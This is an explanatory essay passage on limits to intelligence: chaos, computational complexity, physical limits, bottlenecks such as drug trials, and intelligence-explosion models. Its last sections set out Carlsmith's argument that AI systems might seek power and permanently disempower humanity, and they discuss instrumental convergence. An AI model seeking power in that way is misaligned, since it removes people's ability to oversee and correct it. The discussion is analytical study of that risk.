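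Part of the improvement is specific to GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Tiny errors also grow too slowly in models of this kind. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time instead of 24, tiny errors grew quickly, and forecasts were useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same shortcoming in four newer models that produce probabilities. A month-long fit in a model without this fast growth is therefore weak evidence about the atmosphere.

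A forecaster could not have used the adjusted starting states either, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find them. They say that nobody yet knows how to identify such states in real time. So Heninger and Johnson's ten-day figure reflects present practice, and the best estimates of the limit for single forecasts are a few days higher.

Such estimates call for some caution, though, because they may apply to only one method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that forecasting from past data would require about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. Neural networks that learned from roughly 40 years now rival the best physics-based forecasts. The earlier figure was for searching the records for a day closely resembling today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns.

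### Can anyone predict a person?

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, people would be harder to manipulate, even for a superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from the same investigation, collects the evidence. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 the response is chaotic. Recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic.

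Unpredictable nerve signals don't have to produce unpredictable decisions. The molecules in a tyre move chaotically, but the pressure stays steady. AI Impacts allows that some level of the brain might similarly average out the noise below it. People certainly predict one another well in some matters. A good friend may know you will turn down oysters, even if no one could know which of your neurons will fire first.

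Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable after its details have become unpredictable. No one can tell whether it will rain in Bergen on a given day next year, but October there will very probably be wetter than May. The exceptions are systems whose statistics also change unpredictably and systems that can settle into different patterns depending on how they start. AI Impacts suspects that chaos in humans often falls under these exceptions.

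### Steering without predicting

People can often bring about what they can't predict. Someone balancing a broom on her palm doesn't know which way it will lean in ten seconds, but she keeps it upright by moving her hand whenever it starts to tip.

Suppose that a deviation doubles in a time τ and that she corrects it at intervals of s, each time leaving a small error δ. Before the next correction, the error grows to

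$$\delta \cdot 2^{\,s/\tau}$$

If deviations double every 1.5 days and corrections come daily, the error grows by at most a factor of 1.6 between corrections, however long the process goes on. The steerer only has to predict as far as the next correction.

AI Impacts gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to supply the same sort of input as the disturbances, and do so before the deviations get too large. A person balancing a broom meets both conditions. Someone trying to control a brain might not meet either, because if chaos amplifies the motion of atoms, the corrections would have to be just as small and made inside the skull more than once a second. AI Impacts concludes that completely controlling a human brain is impossible. But complete control is seldom necessary. A person who wants everyone to leave a building can set off the fire alarm without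 knowing what any of them was about to think.

People can also make an outcome independent of what they can't predict. A couple planning a summer wedding can't know in January whether it will rain, so they hire a marquee. Chaos limits reachable sets most severely when an outcome depends on details and no one can correct it along the way or shield it. If a balloonist has to set the hour of next spring's launch today and can't postpone it, neither she nor a superintelligence in her place could do much better than consult the climate records.

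### Problems that outgrow computers

A charity has to choose among *n* projects whose benefits depend on one another. If the only way to find the best combination is to check them all, there are 2<sup>n</sup> to check. At a billion a second, a computer needs 13 days for 50 projects and about 37 years for 60. With a thousand times as much computing, the number of projects *m* that it can handle in the original time is given by

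$$2^m = 1000 \times 2^n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = n + \log_2 1000 \approx n + 10$$

The charity can now consider 60 projects in 13 days. Another thousandfold increase in computing speed would let it consider 70 in the same time. If the computing time grew only as the square of the number of projects, a thousandfold increase in speed would multiply the number of projects by about 32.

Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists, though this is unproven. The blog post *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* argues that some important and ordinary problems will therefore remain difficult even for a superintelligence. Walsh adds undecidable problems, for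 which no program can give the right answer in every case, however much computing power it has. He also thinks a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem even approximately.

The writer Gwern disputes the practical importance of this argument. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he objects that it rests on many questionable premises and ignores both extra resources and the possibility that a small advantage in intelligence brings disproportionate returns. The post *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that NP-hardness results mainly concern methods that must solve every instance of a problem. Walsh himself grants that much of the theory is about worst cases, and that AI systems often get by with rules of thumb.

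The travelling salesman problem, Deutsch's example of a hard problem, shows how much difference an approximate answer can make. A driver has to find the shortest route that visits 1,000 towns and returns home. A computer can quickly find the shortest set of roads that links all the towns. If she drives each of these roads once in both directions, she visits every town and travels twice the roads' total length. The best route, with one leg removed, also links all the towns, so it can't be shorter than these roads. Her trip is therefore at most twice as long as the best route, and better methods usually come within a few per cent of the best.

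So the shortest route may be unreachable even when delivering every parcel this week is easy. This reply helps less the more an outcome depends on being exactly right. An encryption key with one wrong bit is no better than a random one, and anybody can choose a random 256-bit key by tossing a coin 256 times. If the cipher has no weakness, a much more intelligent attacker still has to try the keys, and would do better to look for a copy that the owner wrote down.

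### Energy, matter and distance

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat,

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. The brain's 20 watts would pay for some 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the usual estimates of the brain's capacity as 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. An operation is not the same as an erasure, but the comparison suggests that a computer could use energy many thousands of times more efficiently than a brain. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each of its steps, could in principle avoid Landauer's cost altogether.

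Quantum mechanics also limits the speed of computing. The physicist Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), arrived at about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. To reach that speed, a computer would have to turn all its mass into energy for computing, and it would run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

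Exponential growth exceeds even these numbers. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Lloyd's limit and testing one key per operation, would try all the 256-bit keys in about half a minute but would need around 10<sup>71</sup> years to try all the 512-bit keys. A quantum computer could do the search in roughly the square root of the number of steps. The key's owner could restore the old margin by doubling the key's length again, which would take 512 more coin tosses.

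No signal travels faster than light, which makes size a disadvantage for a mind. Even at that speed, a signal would take more than 40 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, long enough for a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second to complete about 85 million cycles. Such a computer could store an enormous amount, but its distant parts would have to work largely independently.

The speed of light also limits how much of the universe anyone starting from here could ever influence. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this region the *affectable universe* in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The universe's accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies away so fast that nothing we send will catch them. *A Map of the Universe* places the boundary at a redshift of 1.69, where redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. We can see many galaxies beyond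 that boundary, but we can never visit or signal them. Our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars, roughly 3 per cent of the 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> or so in the part of the universe we can observe today. More galaxies cross the boundary as the expansion continues, so anyone who starts later can reach fewer of them.

Chaos makes some possible outcomes unreachable because an agent can't find out how to bring them about. A human settlement beyond the boundary is impossible, so no knowledge would help.

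### Solved games and lost positions

Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if both players play well, and any adult can learn to play that well in an afternoon. Hutter uses the game as an example of a small world in which nobody can act more intelligently than the best strategy. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the example of checkers, which also ends in a draw with perfect play. A team of computer scientists announced a complete solution to checkers in 2007.

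One can classify the positions in a game like this by working backwards from the end, where the result is known. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. The same classification exists for chess, but Hutter points out that searching every line to the end is not feasible in our universe. He says there might be enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

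In noughts and crosses, a player facing two threatened lines can block only one. No amount of intelligence can then save the game against an opponent who sees the winning square, though an inattentive opponent might miss it. Whether a draw is reachable therefore depends on the opponent as well as the player. Intelligence would have been more useful two moves earlier, when the player could still have prevented the double threat.

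Chance can also limit what intelligence can achieve, as it does when a lock's code is chosen at random. In Walsh's physical example, nobody can know with certainty when a radioactive atom will decay.

### How far above us are the ceilings?

Knowing that a limit exists doesn't show how close humans are to it. The speed of light limits how fast a person can travel, but it is about 24 million times faster than the fastest sprinters. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways a task can leave little room for improvement above humans. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, as with forecasting the weather a year ahead. They add that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room. In chess, for example, programs long ago became far stronger than any human player.

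Walsh and Yampolskiy agree that intelligence has limits but disagree about how much these matter. Walsh suspects that some limits emerge from complexity, in addition to the physical ones. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an observed relation between primates' brain size and group size, which suggests that humans can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Yampolskiy, who had listed many of the same limits in earlier work, replies that they may be too far above the human level to affect anything we would notice. Neither measures the distance, so the exchange doesn't settle whether a given limit is just above the human level or vastly beyond it.

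They also disagree about whether shrinking gains would limit a self-improving machine. Walsh imagines a machine whose gains are each half the size of the last, so it never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Yampolskiy answers with another series of shrinking gains, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose sum eventually exceeds any number. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and neither series comes from data about real machines.

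Physical limits are also a poor guide to the distance. At Lloyd's limit, a computer with the mass of a brain would perform about 10<sup>35</sup> times as many operations as the brain does. On a problem where each added item doubles the number of operations needed, that increase adds only about 116 items. On a task with a more efficient method, the same increase could transform the result.

Hutter takes the possibility of a nearby ceiling on intelligence more seriously than most. On the measure he developed with Legg, intelligence has an upper bound because AIXI has the highest possible score. He notes that behaviour once called irrational often turns out to be sensible when observers understand what the person was trying to achieve, so perhaps we are "already near-optimal goal achievers". He doubts this but says he can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than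 worms, and he knows of no good argument that the series should stop near us. The series doesn't show where the ceiling is, but a ceiling exactly at the human level would look like a coincidence that needs explaining.

Even if the maximum possible intelligence is just above ours, agents could still differ greatly in what they achieve. Hutter observes that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which survives or holds power. In many sports, the winner beats the runner-up by a fraction of a second and takes the whole prize.

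## How much does more intelligence add when other things are scarce?

An air force with 40 planes and 40 pilots can put 40 planes in the air, and hiring ten more pilots doesn't raise that number. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of something its *marginal return*. Here the marginal return to pilots is zero until the air force buys more planes. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses planes and pilots in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to introduce "marginal returns to intelligence". He wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

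A *bottleneck* is something other than intelligence, such as time, data or consent, that limits what an agent can achieve. People can often widen a bottleneck, unlike a ceiling, which is fixed. For example, the air force widens one when it buys planes.

### Amodei's five factors

Amodei imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Some people expect such a system to transform the world within days, and others expect it to add very little. He rejects both views and lists five factors that would limit it:

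- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Chaotic systems are hard for any mind to predict.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
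- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Physical laws and chaos limit any intelligence. The other three factors are bottlenecks that Amodei expects intelligence to get around over time. Superintelligent physicists might do little better than today's with today's data, but they could help build a bigger accelerator sooner. Biologists could learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

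An agent could ignore constraints from humans, unlike the other constraints. A company that skips the legally required trials can sell its drug years earlier, so early sale is a reachable outcome. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would choose not to skip the trials.

### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend three of those years thinking, which includes reading, designing molecules and analysing results. The other seven go on trials, during which patients take the drug and everyone waits. If the thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

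$$\frac{10}{7 + 3/k}$$

| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Whole programme | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 10 years | 1.00 |
| 2 | 18 months | 8.5 years | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| 100 | 11 days | 7.03 years | 1.42 |
| Unlimited | none | 7 years | 1.43 |

Thinking a hundred times faster makes the programme only about 1.4 times faster. A further tenfold increase in thinking speed would save ten days, whereas cutting a tenth off the trials would save more than eight months. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. Faster thinking can still make new outcomes possible. A patient with eight years to live gets the drug if the researchers think a hundred times faster but not if they think at today's speed, though a patient with five years to live doesn't get it in either case.

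Extra teams don't shorten the wait, but they do increase the number of drugs. With enough laboratories and patients, a hundred teams could finish a hundred drugs in those seven years. Amodei relies on this when he guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but he is very sceptical about 100 years in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. If a treatment depends on six experiments in a row and each takes a year, it will take at least six years, however many laboratories there are.

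### Can intelligence shorten the trials?

The seven years in the example could shrink. Amodei blames some of the slowness of trials on bureaucracy, but he thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so researchers need a large study to tell its effect from chance.

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about

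$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

patients in each of its two groups, where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the typical spread between patients. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group. A drug four times as strong needs 25, and a hospital can recruit 25 people much sooner than 400. So a more intelligent team can shorten its trials by finding better drugs.

Regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He thinks a year from start to finish is plausible for a drug that works very well. If the trials in the example took one year instead of seven, the programme would take four years at today's speed of thinking and 1.03 years at a hundred times that speed. That is almost four times as fast, compared with 1.4 times as fast when the trials took seven years.

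The vaccines were an especially favourable case, though, because in a pandemic enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill within months to show whether a vaccine protects people. Testing a drug against ageing might take decades. Amodei therefore hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that would show early whether a person is ageing more slowly. Researchers would still have to check that people whose biomarkers improve live longer. Old blood samples from people whose later health is on record could provide some of that evidence without another long wait.

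He also argues that biology has been short of ingenuity as well as time. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

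The delay over CRISPR is good evidence that the missing ingredient was an idea. But biologists knew of thousands of other curiosities in bacteria that led nowhere, and we can pick out the useful one only in hindsight. A scientist's repeated success is weaker evidence, because one great discovery also brings money and gifted students for the next. These doubts make the tenfold figure, which Amodei himself calls a guess, very uncertain, but they don't rule it out.

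### Chollet's conversion ratio

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, thinks the gains from greater intelligence would shrink even without bottlenecks. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in the newsletter Noahpinion. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since further polishing adds little once the ball is nearly perfect. He accepts that individual humans fall a little short of the optimum. He says machines will also have faster processing and perfect recall, but that people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

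The ratio measures how much skill a learner gets from a given amount of experience. Suppose an ideal learner could recognise a new species of bird after 10 examples. Someone who needs 12 can save at most 2 examples by becoming more intelligent, while someone who needs 1,000 could save 990. An optimum exists in both cases, but Chollet's conclusion depends on humans being close to it, and the comparison with a ball doesn't show how close they are.

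Even a nearly perfect ratio wouldn't limit total output. A good hydroelectric turbine already converts about 90 per cent of the water's energy, so a better design would add little, but a country can still build ten more dams. Smith makes a similar reply to Chollet: nobody knows how to raise the human birth rate substantially, but people can keep building data centres to run more artificial minds. Such minds might also pick up knowledge that nobody has written down. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Many employees each know different tricks for making them. Smith suggests that AI could use sensors throughout a factory to gather such tricks and improve on them.

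Chollet could accept all this and call it an increase in resources, because a million copies of a mind need not learn any more efficiently than one. The disagreement is partly about what counts as intelligence. Smith goes further with "cloud laws", regularities that people could exploit but that are too complex for anyone to grasp or explain to a colleague. He thinks human language may follow such laws, since programs now write fluently although linguists never reduced language to simple rules.

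Towell also doubts that external tools are enough. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can think about only around seven of them at once and may miss a pattern that involves all 500. He cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among their many parts, which researchers had tried and failed to do for decades. But human researchers built AlphaFold, so Chollet can count it as one of their external tools. It also learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured. AlphaFold therefore shows that a machine can find patterns people can't, but not that it needs less experience to do so.

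### Do bottlenecks lie near the human level?

Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that few real tasks leave AI as much room to surpass people as chess does. In many fields, they say, trained humans are already close to the "irreducible error", the mistakes nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. They expect AI to be no better at forecasting events such as elections than trained people, especially those working in teams.

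It is hard to tell from the outside whether an error is irreducible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses guessing games with coins in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in response to an earlier essay by Chollet. One way to guess is to use a rule named after Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

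$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Now suppose the results run heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, over and over. The rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, so a player who follows it always bets on tails and loses one bet in three. The losses look like bad luck to that player. Someone who notices the pattern stops losing. If the coin is fair, however, both players lose half their bets, and no amount of intelligence would help.

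Similarly, the binary digits of π look like the tosses of a fair coin, but anyone who recognises them can predict every digit that follows. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about elections, but even if human forecasters had stopped improving, that wouldn't prove it, because the remaining errors could come from patterns that people can't see.

Chollet's earlier essay also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats chance when its results are averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that most of those problems have no pattern, but the actual world is full of patterns, so a mind that can spot more kinds of pattern will do better in practice. Towell uses the theorem against Chollet, arguing that if the best way of learning depends on the problem, humans are at most close to the optimum for the problems their ancestors faced.

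Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discuss bottlenecks more generally in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that progress can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason why AI should stall near the human level. They point out that human intelligence has many limitations too, and people still reached the Moon.

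Go supports their view. Human players had built up knowledge of the game over many generations, but their best play was still far below what was possible. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules, far surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

The argument that it would be a coincidence for the limit to lie at the human level works less well for bottlenecks that don't depend on the agent's intelligence. A seven-year trial takes seven years whether a human or a superintelligence runs it, so the limit doesn't lie at any particular level of intelligence. A more intelligent agent could avoid the delay only if it could do without the trial. AlphaGo Zero had no such delay, because it could play millions of games inside a computer.

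### What if intelligence goes into making more intelligence?

The largest claims about returns to intelligence concern a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. Yudkowsky made an early case for high returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much extra thinking an agent gains when it uses its thinking to improve its own mind. Part of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the changes took a few million years, yet humans can do far more. Large brains also use a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging them unless extra thinking kept improving survival and reproduction.

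The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that nobody should assume such growth would continue. He expects good ideas to become harder to find and thinks a single slow step could hold up the rest of the process. He cites the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but he thinks other factors will limit its effect on the world to less than people imagine.

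Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents an equation from economics that helps to show what they disagree about:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, and the dot means its rate of growth. L is research labour, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero when ideas become harder to find. In that case, technology grows more slowly than exponentially if the number of human researchers is fixed.

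Suppose instead that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. The amount of labour is now the computing power C multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A exceeds 1 and each improvement speeds up the next more than enough to offset the growing difficulty. With λ at 0.8, growth is faster than any exponential if β is 0.5 (an exponent of 1.3) and slower than exponential if β is 1 (an exponent of 0.8). Thorstad's evidence on chips suggests that β is large, but whether it is larger than λ remains open. Ord points out that this model concerns efficiency, so it describes a rapid increase in the amount of artificial labour, not in each worker's intelligence.

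He also warns that we can't confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited stretch unless we already know the shape of the curve. Slow growth at one stage could give way to faster growth later, or the reverse. The warning applies to both the decades of chip-making that Thorstad cites and the few million years of evolution that Yudkowsky cites.

Each round of the loop also takes time. In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes, AI researchers run on the computers they improve. They take two years to double the computers' speed, then one year to double it again, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...), at which point the speed would become infinite.

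Now suppose that each new generation of chips takes at least three months to make. Speed would grow 32-fold in the first four years and 16-fold in each year after that. This growth is still extremely fast, but it is only exponential. Ord thinks some such minimum time is likely, and he regards it as a separate limit from any ceiling on intelligence.

Growth would presumably also reach a maximum level. Ord lists several places where it might stop:

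- the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments
- the limits of what a perfect reasoner could do with the available resources, such as the energy of one star out of 200 billion in the galaxy
- the best possible silicon chip, which may fall far short of what physics allows
- the best possible neural network, which may fall far short of the best program for the same hardware
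- the available training data, which contain little about context or about skills that people can't put into words
- flaws in the original system that make the process stall even earlier

Ord argues that self-improvement might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, although discussions of it often assume that it would reach them and produce a perfectly rational agent. Two systems could also stop at different levels if, say, one ran out of training data and the other reached the limits of its chips. Most of the later items on the list are bottlenecks that people or machines might remove, so growth that had stopped could start again if someone gathered more data or invented a new kind of chip. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) expects progress on general ability to remain slow even if AI automates its own research, arguing that it requires slow contact with the real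 world, one step after another.

### Diminishing on which scale?

Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvement in tasks such as chess. That sounds like a clear case of diminishing returns, but it depends on how we measure chess ability. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the odds that one player will beat the other. Leaving draws aside, the odds are

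$$10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

so each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a program starts level with a certain grandmaster, who never improves, and gains 100 points a year:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning a game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's Elo rating rises at a steady rate and its odds of winning grow exponentially, but its gains in the percentage of games won shrink almost to nothing. Ord compares Elo with odds and says it is unclear which better describes progress in chess. Measures of overall progress in AI have the same problem.

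We can avoid choosing a scale by asking about a particular outcome. If the aim is to have at least an even chance of winning one game, the program can do that from the start, and its later improvement makes no difference. If the aim is to beat the grandmaster a hundred times in a row, a program that wins 99 per cent of its games has a 37 per cent chance, and one that wins 99.9 per cent has a 90 per cent chance. An improvement of less than one percentage point has made the outcome reachable. Similarly, Chollet could be right that further gains in intelligence will be marginal on his scale, but those gains might still matter a great deal for any project in which thousands of steps all have to go right.

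### Evidence from people, programmers and mathematics

Differences among humans provide some direct evidence on returns to intelligence. In 1971, the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Its researchers used the SAT, a university entrance exam that most people take at about 17, to find gifted children of around 12, and followed them for decades. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reports on 320 participants whose scores placed them among the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44 per cent of them had doctorates, compared with about 2 per cent of the American public. Even within the top one per cent, children with higher scores went on to earn more patents and doctorates.

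*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) combined four long-running studies of 48,558 people of all abilities in the United States and Britain. Most outcomes in education, work and health either improved steadily with ability measured in youth or hardly varied with it. The paper found no threshold above which a higher score stopped helping.

These studies count against the common belief that intelligence makes little difference beyond an IQ of about 120. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence far above the human level. The participants differed in family background as well as ability, and some of the outcomes are competitive. If everybody became more able, universities wouldn't appoint more professors.

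The IQ scale is also a problem, because test designers assign scores by how people rank against one another. Equal steps in IQ need not be equal steps in ability, so a straight line on an IQ chart could be a curve on another scale. Only about one person in 80 billion would score 200 on the usual scale, so we can't extend the line to see what a much higher score would bring.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The drug formula would produce the same gap if coding made up 36 per cent of the work on a release and the tools left the other 64 per cent unchanged. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only 56 per cent. Bottlenecks such as testing and deciding what to build could explain the gap, but so could extra code of little value. The result concerns people using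 tools for one part of their job, and a system that could also test the code and plan the product might remove some of the bottlenecks.

Mathematics has fewer outside bottlenecks than most fields. It needs no patients or particle accelerators, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Smith reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for 87 years, and that the open problems left by Paul Erdős are now almost easy for the best models. Yet he sees little change in daily life or employment, and only fairly good growth in productivity. We'd expect fast progress in mathematics and slow change elsewhere if bottlenecks, rather than a lack of intelligence, were holding back the rest of the economy.

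Mathematicians had decades to settle the conjecture, with computers for most of that time, so human ability with ordinary tools was not close to the limit there. But the result doesn't show that the model learns more efficiently than a person, which is what Chollet's claim is about. It may also be weak evidence about other fields. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where a computer can't check them.

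## Can greater intelligence close off good futures?

According to the containment argument, a more intelligent agent can do whatever a less intelligent one can. This assumes that the same action has the same result whichever agent takes it, but people may turn down an offer because the person making it is clever enough to cheat them.

### The trader who lies too well

A farmer has a barrel of olive oil that would fetch 100 in her village. A trader could sell it in the city for 300, and he offers her two thirds of whatever he gets. She has to stay at home, so she must rely on his word about the price. If he is a bad liar, she will catch any attempt to cheat her. If he can forge perfect receipts, he can sell the oil for 300, tell her it fetched 75 and hand over 50.

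| | Farmer gets | Trader gets |
|---|---|---|
| She sells in the village | 100 | 0 |
| He sells in the city and reports the true price | 200 | 100 |
| He sells in the city and forges the receipt | 50 | 250 |

A forger who cares only about money will cheat as soon as he has the oil. The farmer can predict this, so she sells in the village instead. The forger earns nothing, whereas a bad liar would have earned 100. The forger's greater ability prevents a sale that would benefit both sides, which contradicts the strong version of the reach claim. The economist Thomas Schelling studied bargains of this kind, in which people gain from being unable to do something.

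The ability to forge is not enough to ruin the bargain. If the farmer thinks the trader will cheat with probability *p*, she can expect

$$200(1-p) + 50p = 200 - 150p$$

which is more than 100 as long as *p* is below two thirds. A forger with a good name can still get the oil. So can one who convincingly pretends to be a bad liar, but then he gains at her expense.

He could also buy the oil for 200 before he leaves, so that she doesn't have to trust his word. He would need the cash, and he would bear the loss if the price in the city fell. An intelligent trader is more likely to think of such arrangements, but they help only if the farmer can check them, and she has good reason to distrust a contract she can't understand.

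The engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to make checking easier. In the introduction to his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he predicts that AI will produce provably secure software on a large scale, and that this will change what people can verify and whom they can trust. A trader could give up the ability to forge receipts by running his sales through such software. He might then be able to prove this to the farmer and get the bargain back.

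### Whose reachable set grows?

Greater intelligence can enlarge one agent's reachable set while shrinking other people's. Suppose several farms draw water from the same underground source. One of them hires a brilliant engineer and drills much deeper, so it can irrigate through a drought, but the water level drops below everyone else's wells.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) mentions cases on a far larger scale. The inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and fight overseas were catastrophic for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals extinct. Other inventions, such as vaccines, extend what everyone can do. Whether one agent's gain is another's loss depends on whether they compete for the same things and on what the more capable agent wants.

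Carlsmith examines the possibility that AI systems could gain power over the world while humanity permanently loses it. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he judges each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and they will understand what they could do with power over people.
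2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and cause serious harm, say more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
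6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He calls the original estimate highly unstable. If someone gave each premise a probability of 60 per cent, the product would be about 5 per cent, but at 70 per cent each it would be about 12 per cent. A person who is slightly too doubtful or too credulous about every premise will therefore be far too doubtful or too credulous about the conclusion.

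### Would a capable AI seek power?

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the reasoning behind premises like these. An AI system might seek power because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain subgoals help with many different final goals. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or pay for computers. An AI system might succeed in gaining power because it is much better than people at tasks that bring power, because software is easy to copy and there could be many copies of it, or because people hand over control, as an army might do with its drones.

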